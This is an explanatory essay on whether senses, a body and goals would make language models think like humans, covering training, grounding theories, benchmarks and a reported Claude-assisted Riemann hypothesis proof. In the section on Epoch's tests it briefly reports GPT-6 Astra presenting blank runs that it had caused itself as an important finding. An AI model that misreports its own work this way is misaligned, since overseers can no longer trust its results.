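# Would senses, a body and goals make language models think like humans?

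## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Such models run inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where they answer questions, write code and prove theorems. Many philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers hold that these models still cannot think as people do. They usually argue that people learn what words mean by seeing, touching and using the things the words stand for, and think because they want something, while a language model has only the words. They conclude that a model needs senses, a body or tools that it uses toward goals, and a will before it can reason as people do.

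*It takes a body to understand the world*, which a psychologist and a doctoral student in cognitive science wrote for The Conversation in 2023, is a typical statement of the claim. More than 20 years earlier, the psychologist had devised odd household questions to test a computer model of language. The student's team put them to GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-3 rated a stone better than a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin better than a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun better than a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. The two writers argue that people find these questions easy because they have hands that fold paper, hair that a wrapper fits over and jobs with rules about hair. The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined the word "affordances" for what an object lets a particular body do with it. On this view, a model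 without arms or hands can only reproduce the affordances that someone has already written down.

Another version of the claim, from *Human Simulation Computation* (2026), is that language models have no built-in way to form goals, interact with an environment or test an idea by acting on it. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues focus more on the body's internal states, noting that a model can process the word "hunger" but has never needed food. They also point out that when a dinner guest asks "Where is the salt?", a person registers where their own hand is, plans a reach and guesses that the guest would like the salt passed.

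"As people do" can mean several things, and much of the argument depends on which one a writer means. A system might resemble people in what it achieves, in the concepts it uses, in the mistakes it makes or in how it learns, and it can easily do so in one of these ways but not another. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on one of the hardest mathematics contests for American high school students but under 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. The first score matches or beats what people achieve, but no person shows this pattern of errors. Language models also learn differently from people, since even GPT-2, a small early model, was trained on more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

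### How a language model is made

Training starts with an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability that the network gave to the actual next token)

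With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token that the network had rated at 50 percent and 4.6 for one that it had rated at 1 percent. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. Predicting text well can take more than grammar. To give a high probability to the right number after "seventeen times twenty-four is", a network must either do the arithmetic or have memorized the answer.

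Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training produces an approximation of how language continues in any given context, rather than a table of stored sentences. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model does not keep learning from its conversations. To generate text, the surrounding software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

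A model at this stage continues documents and is not much use as an assistant, so developers first train it further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Workers then give feedback by comparing answers that the model has produced (Anthropic's *System Card* for two of its 2026 models lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers), and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the reward model's output as a single number for any piece of text. In the common recipe, only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of 2 points means that the rater picks the higher-scoring one about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning, which is training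 by reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter.

The newest stage uses no human rater. The model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code that can be tested. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) calls this by its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and mentions methods that grade each attempt against others from the same group. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is 0.25. The correct attempts score 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. A growing share of recent progress comes from training after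 the text-prediction stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific review of AI.

These later stages already weaken one part of the claim. *Human Simulation Computation* describes models as systems that developers train on static text and judge by whether their language is coherent. That description fits the first stage well but fits the last one badly, because there a model tries something and a computer checks the result, however fluent the wording. Developers still set the goal, though, by choosing the problems.

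### What current systems take in and do

The premise that a language model has only words was accurate for GPT-3 but is out of date for most leading systems of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, ranked first of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It takes images as well as text but outputs only text. In the general design that Kadambi and colleagues describe for such multimodal models, one component turns a picture into lists of numbers, and another passes them to the language model in a form it can process alongside words.

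Many systems also use tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as a command, such as to search the web or run a program, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each step is still next-token prediction, as Lin notes, but the loop as a whole can work as a controller that makes decisions. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes agents as models that write and run code or use websites and apps on a computer.

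Some models control robots. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) cites PaLM-E, which takes images from the robot's point of view together with an instruction and produces a sequence of actions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations for general-purpose models.

Defenders of the claim can reply that none of this amounts to senses or a body in the way that matters. Kadambi and colleagues make this case, arguing that information in these models flows from input to output with no lasting record of the system's own condition, whereas a person perceives a scene in light of their current needs and plans. So the dispute has moved from whether models get anything besides text to what the additions supply.

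### Grounding, embodiment, agency and will

Writers on the subject often discuss senses, bodies and goals together because people have all three, but a machine can have some of them without the others.

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for, and sensory grounding is grounding through perception. For example, a security camera's software might output "dog" whenever a dog walks past. The word is linked to dogs through light and a lens, but the camera cannot move and has no goals.

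Embodiment means having a body whose movements change what the system perceives next. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns when its bumper hits a wall is embodied in this sense. It has no words to ground, and the goal of a clean floor belongs to the people who built it and switched it on.

An agent pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and acting. A coding assistant that reads an error message, edits a file, runs the tests and reads the next error message is an agent without a body, a camera or a goal of its own, since the user asked for the repair. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, would say that its words can be grounded, because they require only that symbols get consistent meanings from something external, and files and test results are external. A philosopher who thinks grounding requires senses would say that its words are not grounded.

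Will is the hardest of these terms to define. It means having goals that come from the system itself and acting on them unprompted, as a hungry cat does. By this definition, will requires agency, though agency can clearly exist without will. People disagree about whether will also requires a body. A program that set its own tasks and pursued them unprompted would seem to have will, but critics would ask where its goals really came from. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar objection about training on human feedback, arguing that it shifts a model's statistical tendencies so that the model behaves as if it had preferences, but doesn't create desires or purposes.

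Authors use these terms differently, and some apparent disagreements come from that alone. For Ma and Narayanan, embodiment requires presence in the physical world. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, also count virtual environments, so a model that steers a character around a simulated house is embodied by their definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's. Lin's warning against confusing a model's competence with "agency" concerns beliefs and desires, which is close to will.

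### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

"It needs senses" can also mean three things. An ingredient is necessary if no system can think like a human without it, and sufficient if adding it to a language model would produce such thinking. Or it may only help, by making the thinking better or easier to learn.

The household questions show how easy it is to confuse one reading with another. GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, had trained on images as well as text, and it answered all three correctly. This leaves open whether a model must see in order to work out what a map is good for. GPT-4 was also bigger and may have learned from earlier inputs, as the two writers mention, and a text-only model of the same size might have done just as well. Training on images was not sufficient, though. When the writers asked whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off, GPT-4 chose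 the cup. A cup without a bottom is a tube, while the bulb, turned over, is a small bowl. Training on images may have helped, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 differed in too many ways for the comparison to show even that.

Different evidence would bear on each reading. A single text-only system that succeeds would refute necessity, at least for the task in question, and a single seeing system that fails would refute sufficiency. To show that images help, researchers need to compare two models that match in size and training text and differ only in the images. Even if people understand the word "kick" partly by re-running the movement, another kind of system might reach the same understanding by a different route. Chalmers (2023), in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, also distinguishes needing senses to think at all from needing them to think about some subjects,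 such as the look of red.

Tan and Jaiswal argue that a body is necessary for artificial general intelligence, which they define as an autonomous machine that equals or surpasses people across diverse tasks and a broad range of environments. They grant that many single abilities need no body. Their better argument is that a system cannot plan a workable route through a building unless it can tell what will fit through the gaps and what the floor will bear. But their conclusion depends partly on their definition. If the tasks include cooking dinner, a machine that cannot act in a kitchen fails by definition, which tells us little about whether it could reason about cooking.

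### Where the claim comes from

The claim draws on several traditions. In the philosophy of meaning, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990: symbols that connect only to other symbols have no meaning of their own. Embodied cognition, a movement in psychology and philosophy, holds that thinking depends on perception, movement and the state of the body. In robotics, Rodney Brooks's principle that "the world is its own best model" means that a robot should keep looking at its surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal description. Reinforcement learning, the field that Richard Sutton helped to found, treats intelligence as growing out of an agent's pursuit of reward. *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (Heylighen, 2026) argues from the biology of living systems that some states are good or bad for an organism because it has to keep itself going or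 die. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio similarly roots reason in the regulation of the body.

These traditions agree that text is not enough but disagree about much else. Brooks wanted to do without elaborate internal models, while Tenenbaum believes that intelligence begins with such models, in mice as much as in people. Tan and Jaiswal point out that researchers who expect reward to produce general intelligence mostly attach little importance to bodies. Someone can therefore accept one of these positions without accepting the whole list of senses, body, goals and will.

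The opposing view, computational functionalism, is that thinking is information processing and that the hardware makes no difference to it. Ma and Narayanan trace this view to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan take a position between the two views. They hold that an intelligent system must have grounding, but that a digital environment that responds consistently can provide it as well as a physical one. Still, they expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in a body, because it is difficult to build a digital world rich enough to stand in for the real one.

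## Where language models match human thinking and where they differ

If language models think differently from people because they lack senses, a body and goals, the differences should be ones that this lack could explain. How big the differences look depends on whether one compares results, mistakes, concepts or the amount of data needed for learning. Models now do better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, for example, but they all need far more text than a child does.

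### Results

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how many prime numbers lie below a given number, which mathematicians can estimate with a smooth formula. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

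Alpöge published the proof as Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was too long for anyone to referee by reading, so mathematicians had to rely on software.

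The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, not a subtly different one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof.

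The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

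Claude has no body, yet it proved the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpöge, so a body is not necessary for formal reasoning at the highest level. The proof is weaker evidence about whether goals are necessary, because Alpöge chose the problem and steered much of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to a comparable situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested linking about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift when handling a sum of length X, an idea Alpöge says would astonish other mathematicians.

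The proof shows that a system without a body can use and extend mathematical concepts. It can't show that such concepts would have arisen if nobody had ever had a body, because Claude learned mathematics from people, who have bodies and may have started by counting on their fingers.

Mathematicians normally explain a proof to one another long before anyone writes it in a form that a computer can check, but here the computer-checked version came first. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable guide with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages but did not yet include a proof of the central inequality. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

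Models do less well at ordinary research work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models were better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but put too much information into a graphic, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit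 on the length of answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

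Training offers a simpler explanation than missing goals for models' weakness at open-ended work, even though people usually revise a draft because they want it to be good. Developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and no program can reliably check whether a research idea is original or a chart is clear. By contrast, the proof checker Lean identifies exactly which step of a proof fails. On this explanation, models are strongest where feedback is exact and easy to get, whether or not they have goals. Ordinary development also seems to be closing part of the gap. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try.

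### Errors

Models that solve famous problems still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The Google team started from elementary mistakes by AI models that users had shared on social media, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. It kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of leading systems got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people also answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. Each remaining question has three close variants, with changes such as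 different names or a different layout, which makes 136 families of four. Because the team selected questions that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, for which each model answered every question six times. The family score is the probability that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions at once:

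family score = the product, over the four questions, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. C(6, 4) is 15. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and misses the fourth once. For that fourth question c is 5 and C(5, 4) is 5, so the family score is 5/15, or one third, even though the model got 23 of its 24 tries right. The five best models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

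Nobody gave people the strict test, so the 86 percent doesn't show that models do worse than people. The human raters answered each original question once, and they were right 91 percent of the time on the questions that made it into the benchmark. If every human try had an independent 91 percent chance of success, 16 tries in a row would all succeed only about 21 percent of the time. That figure is surely too low, since someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again. But on single tries, the best models made mistakes less often than the raters did.

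The larger difference is in which questions people and models get wrong. Across all the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76 percent, and best on visual ones, at 84 percent. The 18 models averaged 98 percent on mathematical questions and 83 percent on visual ones. The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable, and it is nearly reversed. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean an exact reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

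Mistakes of visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Only 58 percent of the questions include a picture, so the mix of questions does not fully explain that share. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting (23 percent). These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the answers. But when Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the same answers, it put the visual share at 72 percent.

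More reasoning did little to fix these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. This suggests that the model loses the relevant detail before it starts to reason, and that more reasoning can't recover it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also finds consistent weaknesses.

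Some of the other mistakes look more human. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or it accepted a false premise. People did something similar when the team asked them about an event that never happened, and three out of four named a real treaty. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four related questions, it usually missed only one, so it usually had the skill but applied it inconsistently. Yet different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong and made few mistakes on the other three.

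### Predicting what people will choose

Researchers can also train a model to reproduce human choices, including mistakes. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in Nature in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, a text-only model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly picks between slot machines with unknown payouts. Given a description of the task and the participant's earlier choices, Centaur estimates how likely the participant is to pick each option next.

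Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and its internal activity matched recordings of people's brains more closely after the extra training.

Critics reply that a model can predict a person's choice without sharing the person's reason for it. Someone who goes back to a slot machine that has just paid out may want the money, or may be curious whether the luck will last. To predict the choice, Centaur needs to learn only that people tend to go back. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Centaur had learned to predict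 human behavior without having the memory limit that shapes much of it.

This objection is stronger against Centaur as an explanation of human thinking than as a forecasting tool. A text-only model can predict much of what people do in written experiments, so predicting their behavior well can't show whether a system needs senses or goals to think as people do. The experiments also leave out anything researchers can't put into words, such as catching a ball.

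### Concepts

Researchers usually compare concepts by looking at which ones lie close together, so neither people nor the model has to describe them. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers can ask people how alike a robin and a penguin are, measure the distance between the model's lists for the two words, and repeat this for many pairs. If the pairs that people rate as more alike also have closer lists, the model and the people have high representational similarity.

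Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review evidence that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep. For instance, a model may class both robins and penguins as birds without capturing how much more typical a robin seems. The match also appears worse for concepts that people learn largely through their senses and movement. Xie and Alanwar attribute the loss of detail to compression, meaning that models encode meanings more compactly than people do. That explanation does not depend on senses, although seeing and handling things could well give a learner more distinctions to keep.

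People do not all share the same concepts. One study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others meant the same thing. A model could therefore differ from the average person no more than another person does. But training models to suit human preferences narrows the range of their concepts, and none of the models tested is as varied as a human population.

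Xie and Alanwar also call language models the best current models of the human language network, the brain regions that process words and sentences. This resemblance in handling language does not imply that models plan a journey or recognize a face the way people do.

### Learning data

Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which works out to roughly 4,000 to 55,000 words a day. A large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many. A thousand times the highest human estimate is 400 billion words, which an adult reading nonstop at the usual 238 words a minute would need more than 3,000 years to finish.

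But this comparison counts only words, which are a tiny part of the information that reaches a child. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million. At 16 waking hours a day, the eyes would deliver about 4 quadrillion bits by age 20. If a word takes six characters of eight bits each, 400 billion words come to about 19 trillion bits, some 200 times less. Even 40 trillion words, 100,000 times the highest human estimate, would come to less than half of what the eyes deliver. These figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten, but by raw volume a child does not seem to get less data than a language model.

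The amount of data is a poor measure of what anyone can learn from it. Most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, and human behavior conveys only about 10 bits per second. The difference in the kind of data a child gets may matter more. A parent says "dog" while a dog is in the room, and the child can walk over to it, pull its tail and see what happens, or ask what it is called and get an answer. In its first stage of training, a model is given text, and nothing it does changes which text comes next.

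The comparison also ignores evolution, which shaped the brain long before the child heard a word. If much of the brain's structure is inborn, a child could learn from little language without any special help from the senses. Children born blind lack sight, by far the largest stream of data in this calculation, yet they learn to talk without needing thousands of times as many words. So sight alone cannot explain why people need so much less language than models do. Hearing, touch, the ability to act, the company of other people and inborn structure all remain possible explanations.

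### What a sense, a body or a goal could explain

Senses or a body can explain little in formal mathematics. The models that made the visual errors already take in images, so their trouble is the quality of what they extract rather than a missing sense. People count by moving their eyes from one object to the next, and they go back to any part that is unclear. Kelly and colleagues gave the models the whole picture and no tools, so a model could not enlarge the crowded corner and look again. A body makes looking again possible, but a program that crops and enlarges pictures would do much the same. If a model improved with such a program, that would be evidence for the value of acting, but not for the need for a body in the physical world.

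A lack of senses more plausibly explains the missing detail in models' concepts, particularly detail that people see or feel. The rival explanation is compression, and comparing models that differ only in whether they trained on images would decide between the two. Other shortcomings have little to do with senses, a body or goals. Models answer the familiar version of an altered riddle because they have read that version many times. Some of the inconsistency between tries comes from the software that picks each next word partly at random, which would also affect a robot running the same model.

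Missing goals could explain why language models fall short at open-ended work, but the lack of a reliable way to grade such work explains it about as well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 give more direct evidence on this than office tasks do, because nobody tells the model what to aim for. A body matters most obviously for physical work, where robots still do many everyday jobs worse than people.

The largest difference is that language models need far more language than children do, and it is also the hardest to trace to a cause. From the first months of life, a child looks at things, moves among them and wants them, usually with other people around who respond. Because all of this happens together, we can't tell from word counts alone which part lets children learn from so much less language.

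## The argument that words need the senses to have meaning

Several philosophers and linguists argue that a language model could read any amount of text without learning what a single word means, because meaning connects words to things outside language. If they are right, a child's advantage over a model is not only a matter of richer data. Arguments of this kind can be about reference, understanding or performance, and something can have one of these without another. The label on a jar refers to the jam inside without understanding anything. A pocket calculator does sums better than most people, though few would say that it understands them.

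### A dictionary in an unknown language

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses AI programs that handled symbols by explicit rules. Given the sentences "Rex is a dog" and "every dog is an animal", such a program could derive "Rex is an animal". The rule depends only on the symbols' shapes, so it would work just as well on "Rex is a blick" and "every blick is a wug". The people who read the output supply its meaning, as they do with a printed book. Harnad asked how the symbols could mean something to the system itself.

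He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. He thinks this would be hard but perhaps possible for a person who already speaks another language. Codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts, because they know at least one language and can guess what people were likely to write about. But he thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

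Looking words up never leads out of the dictionary. A dictionary has a finite number of entries, so a reader who looks up every word in a definition, and then every word in those definitions, must eventually return to a word they have already looked up. In English, "large" might lead to "big", "big" to "great in size" and "size" to "how large something is". Someone who has seen large things can understand these words even though the definitions are circular, but the learner without a language finds only shapes that lead to other shapes. Harnad adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature, including computer programs, would help no more than the dictionary. His example, written three decades earlier, is close to how developers now train language models.

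Harnad's solution is to build the first symbols on the senses. When a person looks at a horse, the eye and brain form an internal copy of the shape it casts on the retina. By comparing such copies, the person can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another, so the person can't identify horses from copies alone and must also learn which features reliably separate them from everything they might be confused with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback on whether it had named each one correctly. The word "horse" is then attached to the features the network detects.

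Once some words are linked to the senses in this way, they can be used to define others. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one. So even on Harnad's account, most words need only a chain of definitions that ends in words with their own link to the senses.

Harnad also sets a limit on his claim that later users of the argument often leave out. He says that grounding is a problem for theories of the human mind, and that if symbols alone produced all the intelligent performance AI researchers wanted, nobody would have reason to demand that the symbols have meaning of their own. He did suspect that ungrounded programs would keep making absurd mistakes, such as not knowing that a phone still exists after someone hangs it up. That suspicion has not held up well, since the best current models answer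 nearly all such everyday questions correctly, but his point about where meaning comes from does not depend on it.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out that the speaker wants a particular window open.

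In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. But when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has no idea what a coconut is, replies "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

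The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text gets only the words.
3. Words alone, in any quantity, do not contain enough information to learn the relation.

It follows that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predict that such a model would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

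The prediction now looks wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) found current models' answers to catapult questions so plausible that it rewrote the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller had reasoned that people always find new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But a model can learn a general procedure instead. For example, Claude could not have memorized the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it found with Levent Alpöge, because nobody had written one before.

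If the octopus can advise on catapults, does its advice mean anything, or does the islander supply all the meaning? Premise 1 ties meaning to the speaker's intent, but an octopus or a model might lack intentions even if its words have their ordinary meanings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between what a sentence means in the language and what a speaker means by it. A parking sign, for example, means something although the sign has no intentions. So someone could accept that language models have no intentions to communicate and still hold that their sentences have ordinary meanings.

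Research on translation is also evidence against premise 3. Researchers have trained networks on separate piles of text in two languages, with no dictionary or translated sentences, and then matched the two sets of word representations well enough to translate. This is something like the version of Harnad's dictionary task that he called difficult. The method works because words are related to one another in similar ways in both languages. Bender and Koller discuss this work and accept that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That would protect their conclusion, but it would also mean that translation can't be used to test for meaning. Matching English to French still links text only to more text, so it doesn't explain how either language connects to the world.

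Bender and Koller support their case with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers did not pick up a new word from someone talking behind a screen, but did when an adult was attending to the same object as they were. These findings show that children don't learn language from form alone. But television has pictures and sound, and the children lacked a person who responded to them, so the studies are better evidence that learning language requires interaction than that it requires the senses.

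*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### When meaning can be recovered from text

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code published on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They doubt it could work out what a program would output. Colleagues pointed out that published code often contains tests, which specify what result a calculation should give. Bender and Koller replied that a model could learn from tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

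Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) state this dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner is a program that gets more information than the tests offer. It may choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, and it is told truthfully whether the two have the same value there. After finitely many questions, it must store a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then takes any two stored representations and any context, and must always decide correctly whether the expressions are equal there. If the same two programs work for every language in a class, Merrill and colleagues say that the learner can "emulate" the meanings in that class.

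The answer depends on strong transparency, a condition that requires each expression to have the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic satisfies it, since "2+2" is 4 in any sum. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language, and the method fits in a few lines of code. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each one has the same value as the target expression, and stores the position of the first match.

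Suppose a language consists of sums written with the digits 0 to 9 and a plus sign, and the list of its strings begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. For "2+2", the learner asks whether the sum equals each string in turn. It gets four answers of no and then a yes at "4", so it stores position 5. It also stores 5 for "3+1" but stores 6 for "2+3", so it knows that the first two sums are equal and the third is different. The search always ends because the target itself is on the list.

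The learner in this example doesn't know what four apples look like, or even that these marks are about quantities. Merrill and colleagues count its stored numbers as meanings because the numbers preserve which expressions are equal. They accept that a system without grounding can't know which objects in the world an expression refers to. Their positive result therefore concerns one aspect of performance, not reference.

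Without strong transparency, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues consider short programs that check whether n < M. Each program spells out the number n, but M is a constant whose value no program reveals, and it may be infinite. The learner has to store a representation of the comparison that is right for every n. Suppose it has asked about n = 1, n = 50 and n = 1,000, and the comparison was true each time. M could be infinite, which would make the comparison true for every n, or it could be 1,001, which would make it false from n = 1,001 onward. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it has stored the same representation, which must be wrong in one of them. More questions don't help, because M could always be just above the largest n the learner has tried.

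This limit is real but narrow. If n can never exceed one million, 20 well-chosen questions are enough, since each can halve the remaining possibilities. The requirement that the learner never make a mistake is far stricter than anything we ask of people. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key that makes the programs easy to interpret. A single written sentence giving the value of M would solve the problem. Eyes wouldn't help a learner that could still check only one n at a time. The theorem is about what finitely many answers of one type can establish, and text contains other types of evidence.

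Natural languages are not strongly transparent either. The reference of "she" and "here" changes from one sentence to the next, just as the reference of M changes from one language in the class to another. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version of their example and expect natural language to be harder than code, but they say they have proved nothing about natural language.

### Meaning as relations among ideas

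Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's first premise. People understand "justice", although there is no object to point at, and they can imagine an aphid-sized accordion, which has never existed. Their understanding of "postage stamp" also goes beyond the stamps they have seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, made them too small to see, or sold them entirely online, people would still recognize them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

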